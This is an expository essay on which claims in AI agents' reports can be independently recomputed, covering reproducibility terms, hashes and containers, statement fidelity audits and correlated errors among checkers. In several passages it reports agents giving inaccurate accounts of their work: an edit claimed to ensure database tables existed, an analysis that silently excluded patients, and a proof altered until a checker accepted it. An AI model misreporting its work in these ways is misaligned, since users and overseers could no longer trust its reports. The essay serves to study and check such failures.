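# Which claims in AI agent outputs can be independently recomputed

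## What an agent's output claims, and what recomputing it means

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through tools. The computer scientist Jimmy Lin describes agents as models using tools in loops, and *Reproducibility in the Era of AI Agents* (Lin, 2026) names three parts. The model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, produces an instruction. A tool carries it out, for example by listing a folder, searching a file or querying a database. A surrounding program, the harness, passes the result back to the model, keeps the run within its budget and helps decide when to stop. After dozens of these rounds, usually with nobody watching, the agent writes a message about what it did and found.

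An agent's report on its work is often all that anyone reads. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes software developers who hand over a task, leave, and return to a report that "often becomes the primary account" of the work. A second agent that picks up the job later may depend on the same report.

The message is also very short compared with the work behind it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the final messages of coding agents with logs of their actions across 5,115 recorded sessions. The median session had 59 actions, such as reading a file, editing it or running a command, and the median message had four claims. On average, a message referred to about one action in eleven. A language model given only the messages and asked to list the kinds of action behind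 them recovered roughly a fifth. Research agents also produce a lot of material. In the user study in *Atlas* (2026), 28 runs on research questions lasted 84 minutes on average and left about 170 items each, including retrieved papers.

### Six claims from an invented report

Suppose a small research group runs a clinical trial and collects its measurements through a web service of its own. It asks an agent to analyse the latest data, repair a known bug, look up earlier trials and review the service's security. The group is invented, and so is the report it gets back:

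> (A) The treated group's mean symptom score is 12.4% lower than the control group's (p = 0.03).
>
> (B) The patch fixes issue 218 and breaks nothing.
>
> (C) Three earlier trials found the same effect.
>
> (D) The upload parser has a flaw that an outsider can trigger.
>
> (E) I read all 212 files and ran the tests twice.
>
> (F) The remaining risk is low.

The p-value in (A) means that if the treatment did nothing, a difference at least this large would still turn up about three times in a hundred. A patch is a change to a program's code, and issue 218 is an entry in the project's list of known bugs. The upload parser is the part of the service that reads the files people send in.

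A claim is one statement that can be true or false separately from the rest, so strictly speaking (B) and (E) each contain two claims. For example, a patch can fix issue 218 and break something else.

The six lines rest on different things, though they look much alike on the page and a hurried reader will probably believe all of them or none. The figure in (A) came, or should have come, from arithmetic on a data file that still exists. (B) is about how a program behaves, including in situations nobody has tried. (C) depends on papers that other people wrote, and (D) on whether someone can produce a file that makes the parser fail. (E) is about what the agent itself did. (F) is a judgment, and it is hard to name an observation that would prove it wrong.

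### Taking someone's word, and checking

A reader who accepts a claim because of who made it is relying on testimony, which is how people learn most of what they know. Testimony works tolerably well between colleagues, who have track records and something to lose. It also works for people who supervise machinery, because somebody designed the gauges to show them what the machine is doing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich point out that an agent's report is different from a gauge, because the same process that did the work also wrote the report.

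The other option is to check the claim. Yang and colleagues describe a real session in which a user reported that a program kept failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added some code and wrote that this "ensures tables exist" before anything looked for them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The new code called a routine that threw away every database command it received, because each one began with a comment. The agent had made the edit, but the edit did not have the effect the agent claimed. The user could find that out by restarting the server, without judging how reliable the agent was.

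Checking a claim still requires some trust. The user relied on the server to report its errors properly, but that is a narrower assumption than an agent's general honesty and competence, and easier to test. Checking also requires something to run or inspect, in this case a program that the user could start. An artifact is anything that comes with a claim and that a checker can run or inspect, such as code, data, a test, or a quotation with its source. A claim is trust-based when there is nothing to run or inspect, so accepting it depends on the honesty or competence of whoever makes it or vouches for it.

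### From the figure button to the Recomputation Manifesto

Scientists faced this problem long before AI agents existed, when human authors published figures drawn by computer. The geophysicist Jon Claerbout's group at Stanford began experimenting with a remedy in 1990. *Electronic Documents Give Reproducible Research a New Meaning* (Claerbout and Karrenbach, 1992) describes papers on CD-ROM with a button in the figure captions that let readers recalculate a figure from its data, parameters and programs. To test a whole document, a person deleted every figure marked as reproducible, checked that none remained, rebuilt them all and checked whether they matched the originals. Claerbout and Karrenbach wrote that judging the result no longer required an expert and that "a clerk can do it."

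They acknowledged that it did not work for everything. Somewhat more than half of the 246 illustrations in their latest progress report were reproducible, and each caption marked whether its figure was. The others were mostly line drawings, and some came from a parallel computer or from other sites. A clerk can confirm that a figure can be reproduced, but this does not establish its fidelity, meaning whether it supports the sentence printed next to it.

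The best-known statement of this idea is in *WaveLab and Reproducible Research*, where the Stanford statisticians Buckheit and Donoho (1995) summarized Claerbout's view. In their summary, an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship", and the scholarship itself is the complete software and the instructions that produced the figures. They thought publishing the figures without the software was like announcing a theorem without the proof.

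Their evidence came mostly from their own embarrassing experiences. After one 18-hour day they had a few hundred sheets of paper, all versions of some thirty figures, and had great trouble telling which ones matched the settings described in the article. In another story, which they admit combines two true incidents, an author kept the details vague in print because he had forgotten which parameters gave the nice picture. Nobody in these stories was trying to deceive anyone, and the case for recomputing agents' results likewise does not depend on supposing that agents lie.

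In April 2013 Ian Gent, a computer scientist at the University of St Andrews, published *The Recomputation Manifesto*, a short document whose first point was that computational experiments should be recomputable for all time. "Recomputation" was an old word (the *Oxford English Dictionary* dates it to 1766), but Gent (2013) gave it a technical meaning, the replication of computational experiments. *Case Studies and Challenges in Reproducibility in the Computational Sciences* (2014) credited him with the term.

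Gent thought that publishing source code was only a small step. His example was SHRDLU, a famous AI program. Its complete source code survives, but nobody can run it, partly because Terry Winograd, who wrote it, had modified his copy of the programming language Lisp and those modifications are lost. Gent wanted people to deposit a virtual machine, a simulated computer on which the experiment had already run successfully.

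Chris Drummond argued in 2009 that repeating an experiment exactly is a poor substitute for repeating it with some conditions changed, and is "not worth having". Gent replied that if people could have repeated the original cold fusion experiments exactly, they could have found the flaw or, failing that, studied whatever had produced the effect. Gent seems right about an agent's report, because the first doubt about (A) is whether the computation produced 12.4% at all, and an exact repeat answers that. Drummond's objection applies to the next doubt, which is whether the computation was sensible.

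### Repeatability, reproducibility, replicability

Researchers have three established words for doing a piece of work again, and they have used them inconsistently for decades. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a computing society that awards badges to papers whose results hold up, sorts them by who does the work and with what. Lin quotes its current wording:

- Repeatability means the same team and the same setup. A researcher "can reliably repeat her own computation".
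- Reproducibility means a different team and the same setup. An independent group gets the same result with the author's own artifacts.
- Replicability means a different team and a different setup. An independent group gets the same result with artifacts that it developed "completely independently".

Until 2020, the ACM used "reproduced" and "replicated" the other way round. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that it swapped them to match usage in other fields, so a 2018 badge that reads "replicated" means what "reproduced" means today.

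The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) distinguishes the two terms by whether the data are new. It defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same input data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies of the same question that each collected their own data.

Claim (A) shows where the two schemes agree and where they differ. If the agent runs its own script a second time and gets 12.4% again, that is repeatability, and the reader has gained little because the agent also reported the second result. If somebody in the research group runs the agent's script on the same data, both schemes would call it reproducibility. The National Academies would call a new trial with new patients replication. If a statistician writes a new script for the old data, the National Academies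 would not call it replication because the data is not new, and it is not quite reproduction because the code is different. The ACM's scheme comes closer to covering this case, although the statistician still reuses the data. The case should have a name because this kind of check takes little work and catches errors that rerunning the agent's script would only repeat. Replication is therefore best defined broadly, as testing the same claim with new data or with independently made artifacts. Re-execution is running the same procedure on the same inputs and comparing the outputs.

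Recomputation in Gent's sense falls under reproducibility, which the National Academies describe as including a second researcher "recomputing the original results".

Most of what agents deliver is not an experiment, and many claims can be checked without repeating what the agent did. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that will produce different proposals if it is run again on the same problem, because the underlying models do not behave identically from run to run. But each published result comes with the solution and a program that verifies it, so anyone can recheck the result without the agent. Only the claim needs to be recomputable. A claim is recomputable when a party independent of the agent can confirm or refute it by applying a stated procedure to available artifacts, without relying on the agent's word.

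That party may well be another agent. Lin expects people to point an agent at a collection of code and tell it to reproduce the results. Checking then takes far less work, but the second agent's report that it got the same number is also only testimony unless it comes with something to inspect.

### Hashes, signatures, seeds and containers

Four technical devices come up again and again when people check each other's computations.

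A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length string that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different string, and with a sound hash function nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same string. Two people can therefore confirm that they hold the same 60-gigabyte file by comparing 64 characters.

A digital signature ties a file to a person or organisation with a pair of keys. The signer uses the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file, but not that its contents are true.

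A program computes its "random" numbers from a starting number called a random seed, and the same seed gives the same sequence every time. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich fixed their seed at 20260910, and rerunning any of their analysis scripts reproduces its output byte for byte.

A software container packages a program with the libraries and settings it needs, so that the program runs in much the same way on another machine. It is similar to Gent's virtual machine but lighter, because it uses the core of the host computer's operating system instead of including its own.

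### The benchmark: a proof that a computer can check

Mathematics shows how far checking can go. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and was too long for anyone to read. By the next day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same proof file, and two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem proved was the hypothesis exactly as experts had already written it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Several separately written checkers had also accepted the proof, which guards against bugs in any one of them, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. Sutherland (2026), in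 *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran a set of these checks with the help of an AI agent and posted the files, their hashes and the commands, so anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the fastest check in under four minutes. The phrase "checked in Lean" is not enough by itself, though, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had warned a week earlier that AI-written Lean code needs some tests first. There is much less to check the claims in the invented report against. No expert wrote down beforehand what "breaks nothing" has to mean for the patch in (B). The three trials in (C) happened in clinics, and no file records everything that happened in them. No program can settle whether the risk in (F) is low.

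## When a claim is recomputable, and when a check misses the claim

A claim is recomputable if someone independent of the agent can confirm or refute it. All six of these conditions must hold: the claim has a fixed wording and scope, the checker can obtain the inputs, somebody has stated the procedure, a rule settles what counts as a match, the checker is actually independent, and the checker has the resources to run the check.

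### Six ways to fail

Even a claim in elementary mathematics can be ambiguous. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, gave three mathematical programs the claim that the largest value of x·e^(−x), for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or 0.36788…, so the claim is false if 0.37 is exact and true if it is rounded. Two programs refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, and the third reached no conclusion on either. More computing would not settle which reading the author meant. Claim (A) is similarly ambiguous, since "the treated group" could mean everyone who enrolled or only the patients who finished.

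Even a precise claim with an obvious checking procedure can become impossible to recompute if its input disappears. For example, an agent may quote a web page word for word, and the page's owner may rewrite it the next day. A checker can open the page, but the version the agent quoted is gone. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard record for agents to attach to their claims. For a citation, the record includes a hash of the source as the agent retrieved it. A checker can use the hash to tell that the page has changed, but not to recover the old version.

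The author in Buckheit and Donoho's story presumably still had his data, but he had lost the procedure because he forgot which parameters gave the nice picture. The same loss is easy to miss in statistics, because a p-value depends on choices that a short report seldom lists. Eigner and colleagues describe a statistical checking tool that fills these gaps with fourteen default rules. For example, it assumes that tests are two-sided, and it uses Welch's test, which compares two averages and allows the groups to vary by different amounts, when the report gives no information about the variation. These defaults make a check possible, but the agent may have made different choices.

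In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students each write the same missile-defence program and compared the outputs on a million tests. They needed a matching rule because, in earlier work on the same problem, some programs had seemed to fail when they did equivalent arithmetic in a different order and produced slightly different numbers. They therefore gave every programmer the same function for comparing numbers to limited precision.

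The choice of rule can change the outcome. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Some programs tested an angle with a formula that is equivalent in exact arithmetic, but failed in borderline cases because the comparison allowed small differences. Eigner and colleagues set their tolerances before the run. Two statistical programs agree if their results match to one part in a million, or to one part in ten thousand if a program reaches its answer by successive approximation.

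A check is not independent if it asks the agent to mark its own summary out of ten and accepts anything above seven. The wording, inputs, rule and price are all fine, and anybody can run the check, but the result always depends on the agent's judgement of its own work. Asking the same model again adds little. In a pilot study by Kadaboina, three calls to one model, at the setting that minimises randomness, gave identical verdicts on whether pieces of code contained a bug, so the second and third calls added no information.

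Cost is the condition most likely to change with time, and a claim can become recomputable simply because computing gets cheaper. The million tests took Knight and Leveson several hundred hours of computer time per program, on fifteen machines, between May and September 1984. Hardly anyone who doubted their counts could have afforded to repeat the work, though it was possible in principle. In 2026 Ron and colleagues put 48 programs through a million tests for a single paper.

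A claim can meet all six conditions and still be false. If 0.37 is read as an exact value, for example, the claim about x·e^(−x) is recomputable but false.

### Recomputable by whom?

Several of the conditions depend on who is checking. The research group cannot publish its patients' records, so the public cannot recompute (A), but an auditor who signs a confidentiality agreement can. If the group deletes the records, nobody can recompute it, even if the agent was honest.

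Kadaboina works through an audit example in which an agent places an insurance applicant in a price tier and leaves three records: the applicant's credit score and other features, with a pointer to the stored file; the rule it applied; and the relevant passage of company policy, with a hash. An examiner from New York's financial regulator could fetch the records and rerun the checks, though so far the example runs only on stand-ins for an insurer's systems. For everyone else the claim is still trust-based, but they are trusting an examiner from outside the company who has a duty to check.

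Checks also differ in how conclusive they are. A program that tests a formula on a thousand values can confirm it only for those values, and Eigner and colleagues label such a result differently from a general proof. If a check queries a commercial language model, repeating it may give a different answer even with the same settings. Kadaboina attributes this partly to rounding differences when the hardware handles many requests at once and partly to providers updating their models without notice. An auditor can still rerun such a check and record any difference.

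### Claim, artifact and verdict

A claim can meet all six conditions and pass its check even though the check tested something else. Eigner and colleagues are concerned with this problem because AI now produces results in bulk. In October 2026 OpenAI released 719 AI-written mathematics manuscripts, and about 42% of the main results came with Lean versions. At that rate software will do most of the checking, so it matters what passing a software check establishes.

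A check involves a claim, an artifact such as a script or a formal theorem, and a verdict, which is what the tool reports, such as "proof accepted" or "p < 0.05". A well-tested tool gives the right verdict for the artifact. If the statistics program R reports p = 0.03 for a given table and test, then 0.03 is the p-value for that table and test. But R can't check whether the table and test match the claim, because it never receives the sentence in the report.

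Suppose the trial behind claim (A) enrolled 240 patients. A line near the top of the agent's script drops everyone who missed a visit, which leaves 198. The script then compares the two groups and prints a difference of 12.4% and p = 0.03. The report does not mention any exclusions.

A member of the group checks the claim. She confirms the data file by its hash, runs the script, and gets a difference of 12.4% with p = 0.03. She rewrites the final test in another programming language, and the numbers agree to six digits. Her work is correct, but her results cover only 198 of the 240 patients. Most readers would take the sentence in the report to be about all 240, for whom the difference might be 7%, with p = 0.11. The agent may not have meant any harm, since dropping incomplete records is an ordinary step that is easily left out of a four-claim message.

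### Auditing the match

The term for what the script lacks is statement fidelity. In the definition that Eigner and colleagues give, an artifact is faithful to a statement if it establishes the statement with:

- the same objects;
- the same quantifiers in the same order ("every patient has some dose that works" is a different claim from "some dose works for every patient");
- the same hypotheses;
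- the same conclusion, including every quantitative detail;
- the same presuppositions, meaning that everything the claim names exists and is well defined.

In statistics, the quantitative details include the population, the test, the error rate and any correction for running many tests at once. The script gets the population wrong. Argument fidelity is stricter because it also requires the artifact to follow the author's own argument. It matters to people who want to check their reasoning as well as their result.

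To check fidelity, someone writes the claims down word for word and freezes the list before any tool runs, so that nobody can later swap a hard claim for an easier one. Whoever writes the code for each tool works from the frozen claim, never from another tool's code, because a copied misreading would make the tools' results agree.

The next step is back-translation, in which the auditor translates each artifact literally back into a sentence and compares it with the claim. The script would become "Among patients who attended every visit, the treated group's mean score was 12.4% lower", but the report omits the restriction to patients who attended every visit.

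Back-translation can also go wrong, since someone who misread a script once may misread it again. Perturbation tests depend less on reading. The auditor changes one item that should matter according to the claim, then reruns the check. If the result stays the same, the artifact did not use that item. For example, the auditor could change the score of a patient who missed a visit from 20 to 90 and rerun the script. If the p-value stays exactly the same, the script must have left her out, because a comparison of all 240 patients would have changed. The auditor could repeat this for each patient.

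The audit ends with one of five verdicts for each claim:

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| FAITHFUL | The audit turned up no mismatch |
| PROOF-CHANGED | The claim is true, but the artifact reaches it by another route than the author's |
| STATEMENT-CHANGED | The artifact answers a different question |
| UNDECIDED | Nobody can establish fidelity, for example because the claim is ambiguous |
| NOT PROVEN | A faithful attempt failed |

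When several verdicts apply, the worst one counts. STATEMENT-CHANGED is the worst because a reader would mistake the result for an answer to the original question. It is also the right verdict on (A). No tool can decide for the group whether to rerun the analysis on all 240 patients or add the missing words to the sentence.

This is still mostly a design. Eigner and colleagues ran their mathematical tools on two short claims without running the audit, and they describe the statistical tools without evaluating them. The same AI writes the code for every tool, the back-translations and the audit, so it could misread a claim the same way each time. Even so, freezing the wording and perturbing the data take very little effort, and either would probably have caught the missing 42 patients.

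### Can a program decide whether the match is faithful?

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, studied the translation of mathematical prose into Lean and proved that no program can compare a claim with its artifact in every case.

Their example is a textbook with a numbered list of polynomials p₀, p₁, p₂, … with whole-number coefficients. The author picks a number e and defines n_e as the smallest natural number n for which the equation

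p_e(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. The author then sets r_e = 1/(n_e + 1) and remarks that (r_e + 1)² = r_e² + 2r_e + 1. This is school algebra, provided that r_e exists. For some polynomials the equation has a solution for every n, so there is no smallest n without one, and r_e is not a number at all. A faithful translator has to translate the remark when r_e exists and decline when it does not.

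Lean's acceptance does not show which case it is. For the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, every n has a solution (x₁ = n and x₂ = 0), so r_e does not exist. But Lean's library has an operation that returns the smallest element of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this operation gives r_e the value 1 without warning, and Lean accepts the remark.

Bastounis and colleagues proved that if the list contains all such polynomials and there are at least nine x's, no algorithm can tell for every e whether n_e exists. The proof uses a classic theorem that any computer program can be turned into a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n. Asking whether the equation has no solution for some n is therefore the same as asking whether the program runs forever on some input. No algorithm can always answer even the halting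 problem, which asks whether a program stops on one given input. This question is harder, because a machine that was given answers to the halting problem still could not always settle it. Bastounis and colleagues also added more layers of "for every" and "there is" to obtain definitions that are harder still, without limit.

The theorem rules out a translator that never makes a mistake and always answers with either a faithful translation or "this cannot be translated". It does not rule out one that sometimes answers "I don't know", and the verdict UNDECIDED allows that answer. The theorem is also about an infinite family of definitions as a whole, so it implies nothing about any single claim, and one line of reasoning was enough to settle the case of x₁ + x₂ − n.

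The proof establishes even less outside formal mathematics. Eigner and colleagues go further than it does when they conclude that, for research results of every kind, no general procedure can decide whether artifact and claim match. Trial data are finite, so a program can check whether the script used all 240 patients by listing the rows. The halting problem does apply directly to claims about what software does on every possible input, such as "breaks nothing". Nobody has defined "the same effect" in (C), and that is a better reason than undecidability to keep a person involved. People can't solve the halting problem either, but whoever asked for the analysis can explain what question it was supposed to answer.

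The mismatches that Bastounis and colleagues found in practice are probably more instructive for other fields than the theorem. One comes from OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. An estimate in the paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, but the nearest Lean version requires five, so Lean confirms the final theorem but not that estimate as printed. In another test, they gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true statement and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a correct proof with the error repaired. An agent that revises until the checker accepts its proof has no reason to preserve the original argument, and the same is true when code only has to pass its tests.

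### When checkers agree

An obvious way to check a doubtful reading is to get a second one from someone working separately. If the two agree, it seems unlikely that both people made the same mistake. Engineers have built safety systems on this reasoning since the late 1970s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority result. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions against each other and treating the output as correct whenever they agreed, without working out the right answer.

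Knight and Leveson doubted that separately written programs fail independently. Their 27 programs, from two universities, were good. Each had passed 200 acceptance tests, and 23 of them were right on more than 99.9% of the million tests that followed. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that none fails on a given test is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

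If P₀ is the chance that no program fails and P₁ is the chance that exactly one fails, then the chance that two or more fail together is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that this would happen in about 127 of the million tests. It actually happened in 1,255, and in two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

About half of all the faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one of them, when testing whether three points lie on a line, considered an angle of zero but forgot that it can also be 180 degrees. One explanation Knight and Leveson offered is that some parts of a problem are harder, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the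 experiment, and the pair answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. In a later analysis, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would do little to reduce the shared failures.

Programs written by AI agents also tend to fail on the same tests. Ron and colleagues used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 tests, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest one that contains them. Taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number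 of failures from 387 for a single program to 131. But the worst groups still failed on 419 tests, because a majority vote cannot remove an error that two of the three programs share.

The same holds for language models that grade other models' answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate how many independent judges a panel is worth. If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, the effective number is

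n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Ten judges with a correlation of about 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was still right on 93% of the pairs in that test, more than any other panel's, but three agreeing votes did not amount to three independent pieces of evidence.

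A check can work better when models from different families each solve the problem without seeing the proposed answers or one another's work, as in *LLMs as a Jury* (2026). The models then tend to agree when they are right and give different answers when they are wrong, although shared errors limit how well this works. In *HALLMARK* (2026), for example, two models checking references missed the same thirty invented ones. Looking up each reference in a database would be a different kind of check, with different weaknesses.

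Agreement among checkers is weakest as evidence when the question is whether a translation kept the original meaning. In 2026 a Meta project translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean and relied mainly on other AIs to check this. The project reported 56% of the target statements in one book as done, but Bastounis and colleagues quote a critic who looked at that book and could not find a single accurate statement.

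Eigner and colleagues hold that agreement between tools is never evidence that an artifact matches its claim. This seems right when the checkers share a script, but too strict when they don't. Two statisticians who receive only the sentence in (A) and the data would probably use all 240 patients, get 0.11, and so expose the exclusion. But if the file has blanks for missing scores and both statisticians read a blank as zero, they will agree on a wrong number.

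### Sorting claims by what they rest on

Which check suits a claim depends on what the claim is based on. Kadaboina sorts agents' claims by their basis into four types, which he derives from *pramana*, the term in classical Indian epistemology for a means of valid knowledge.

| Type | What it rests on | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Direct observation or a stored record | Fetch the record and compare the value |
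| Inference | Reasoning from earlier claims | Replay the reasoning |
| Analogy | Similarity to a known case | Recompute the similarity |
| Citation | An authoritative source | Fetch the source and check the quotation |

Each check ends in VERIFIED, REJECTED or UNVERIFIABLE. UNVERIFIABLE distinguishes claims that nobody could check from claims that failed.

The six conditions apply to every claim, and the typology helps identify which artifact to ask for. It also separates the claims in sentences that seem to make only one. (A) contains measurements, the patients' scores, and an inference from them to a difference and a p-value. Every score matches its record and the arithmetic replays correctly, so the omission of the 42 missing patients shows up only if the agent has to list "patients who missed a visit do not count" among its premises. (C) combines citations with an analogy, since it asserts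 both that three trials exist and that their effects resemble this one. (E) is a measurement if somebody kept a log, and (F) is an inference without a stated rule.

The scheme suits (B) and (D) less well. These claims are about how a program behaves, which can be observed directly. That would make them measurements, but the prescribed check is to look up a stored record. Rerunning the program is a better check for a patch or a security flaw.

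A VERIFIED result can also mean very little. If an agent claims that two cases are similar but records no similarity score, the check returns VERIFIED as long as the computation produces any number. Kadaboina points this out himself and advises regulated companies to require a score. In the insurance example, the examiner can confirm that the rule puts this applicant in this tier, but the regulator has to judge whether that rule is a rational way to price insurance.

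## Running the work again: environments, data and randomness

The group member who checked claim (A) ran the agent's script and got 12.4% on the first attempt. She was lucky, because most research code fails when someone else runs it on a clean machine, and code that does run often produces different results. A failed rerun is also weak evidence against a claim, since a missing library will stop the script whether or not the analysis is sound.

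### What the checker has to pin down

To re-execute (A), she needs to know and restore six things:

1. The code. Version-control software such as Git computes an identifier from the contents of each saved state of a project, so a single string picks out the exact script.
2. The data, with a hash for each input file.
3. The dependencies, meaning the libraries that the script uses and the libraries that those use in turn, each with its version number.
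4. The operating environment, which includes the operating system, its language settings and its time zone.
5. The hardware, especially the type and number of processors if the program divides its work among them.
6. The random seed of every program that draws random numbers.

She then starts from an empty machine, so that the script can't rely on anything left over from the agent's session. Disconnecting the machine from the internet is also wise, because a download that nobody mentioned will then cause an error. Before running the script, she decides how closely the outputs have to match. The hardware and the seeds can change the result of a simulation or a neural network, but they hardly matter for a simple comparison of two averages.

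### How often research code still runs

Several groups have tried this on large collections of published code, mostly with a program that downloads each project, installs what it seems to need and runs it. Many of the collections are of Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine text, pieces of code called cells, and each cell's output. *Characterising Bugs in Jupyter Platform* (2025) describes a 2019 study that took 1.4 million notebooks from the code-sharing site GitHub. In *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution*, Trisovic (2021) ran files in the statistics language R from the Harvard Dataverse, where researchers deposit the data and code behind their papers. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (2023) ran notebooks that accompany biomedical articles.

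Those three studies are old now, but newer ones have not found much improvement. In *Computational Reproducibility of R Code Supplements on OSF*, Saju, Holtdirk and colleagues (2025) tested R scripts from the Open Science Framework, another repository. In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026) returned to 443 of the biomedical notebooks and built a container for each project.

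| Code | Number tested | Ran without error | Gave the same results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub notebooks, 2019 | 1.4 million | 24% | about 4% |
| Dataverse R files, 2021 | over 9,000 | 26%, or 44% after automatic cleaning | – |
| Biomedical notebooks, 2023 | 10,388 | 1,203 (12%) | 879 (8%) |
| Open Science Framework R scripts, 2025 | 460 | 119 (26%) | – |
| Biomedical notebooks in containers, 2026 | 443 | 59 (13%) | 15 (3%) |

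The rows don't form a trend, since the samples and methods differ. The 2023 row counts only notebooks whose declared libraries would install. Unattended runs also fail on problems that a person could often fix in a minute, such as an incorrect file path. But people can't fix everything. In *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026), only two of 19 notebooks were fully reproducible, and 11 of the 15 definite failures came from data files that the researchers had not shared.

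The other causes are mostly mundane too. Of the 264 projects that Saju and colleagues could still retrieve, 261 had no file listing the libraries they needed. Missing packages caused 26% of the script failures, and wrong file or folder paths caused another 19%. Samuel and colleagues found notebooks that needed a password for a cloud service, and a container cannot restore an expired key. About a quarter of their notebooks used random numbers, the clock or the machine's settings, so many of those could not have reproduced their original results exactly even if everything else was right.

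An agent can avoid most of this by recording its library versions and packaging its data as it works. Agents can also repair other people's code. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (2026) started from five R studies that reproduced fully, introduced typical faults, and had coding agents edit and rerun the scripts until they worked. It concluded that agents can save much manual labour. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on published results and examined how they respond when given the original paper.

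An agent that repairs a script by dropping unreadable rows has changed the analysis. An agent that knows the published number may also stop debugging once the script produces it, even if errors remain. The checker therefore needs a list of every edit the agent made.

### Containers, Nix, workflow managers and notebooks

People often recommend containers for recreating a software environment, but it matters whether they mean a container image, which is a finished snapshot of the software, or a Dockerfile, which is the recipe Docker uses to build an image. In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) collected 5,298 Dockerfiles that had worked in 2023. Less than two years later, 72% still produced an image, but none of these images had the same hash as the original. Among the 1,096 pairs of images whose contents they could compare, only 70 had the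 same version of every package. If a Dockerfile lists a library without a version, Docker installs whichever version is current when it builds the image.

A saved image avoids that if somebody keeps it. Malka and colleagues knew where 3,620 of the original images had been stored, but could retrieve 1,541 of them.

Two images built in a row from the same recipe can differ. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) built images twice from each of 1,123 recipes, and 30 recipes gave identical images. Standardising the timestamps made another 209 identical. Most of the rest still differed in things like logs, caches and file order. None of these differences would affect (A), but a new version of the statistics library might.

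The functional package managers Nix and Guix take a stricter approach. They treat a software package as a mathematical function whose output depends only on its declared inputs, including the source code, the compiler and every library. The build runs in a closed environment that can't access undeclared software, and the result goes into a folder whose name includes a hash of the inputs. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) rebuilt 709,816 Nix packages from 2017 to 2023. More than 99% still built, and between 69% and 91% were bit-for-bit identical, depending on the snapshot date. The test somewhat favored Nix because it took the source code and build environments from the project's own archive, and some of that code may have vanished from its original site. Nix also doesn't solve the problem of a missing data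 file or an unrecorded seed.

A workflow manager such as Make or Snakemake records which script and input files produce each output file, and runs the steps in order. This catches steps that somebody did by hand and forgot to record, such as renaming a column in a spreadsheet. It doesn't pin library versions unless each step also specifies its environment.

Notebooks keep code next to its output, but the author can run the cells in any order. They can run the second cell, use its result in the fifth, delete the second and save a notebook that no longer runs from top to bottom. *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) reports that a follow-up to the large GitHub study tried other cell orders and raised the share of reproducible notebooks from 4.90% to 15.04%.

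For (A), the agent could reasonably deliver one workflow that runs from the raw data to the printed 12.4%, inside a saved image.

### Reproducible builds

The source code of a free program is public, but most people install a compiled file, which a build machine has translated from the source into processor instructions. An attacker who controls the build machine can add a backdoor that isn't in the source. Reproducible Builds' *Reproducing Debian in the real world* (2026) defines a build as reproducible if, from the same source, build environment and instructions, "any party can recreate bit-by-bit identical copies".

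Anyone can then build the program and compare hashes. If several independent builders get the same file as the distributor, they rule out tampering that affected only the distributor's machine. An attacker would have to compromise every builder's machine or a compiler they all use. Comparing hashes would not reveal a backdoor in the public source, because every builder would reproduce it. For claim (B), a reproducible build can confirm that the service the group is running contains the patch, but not that the patch fixes issue 218.

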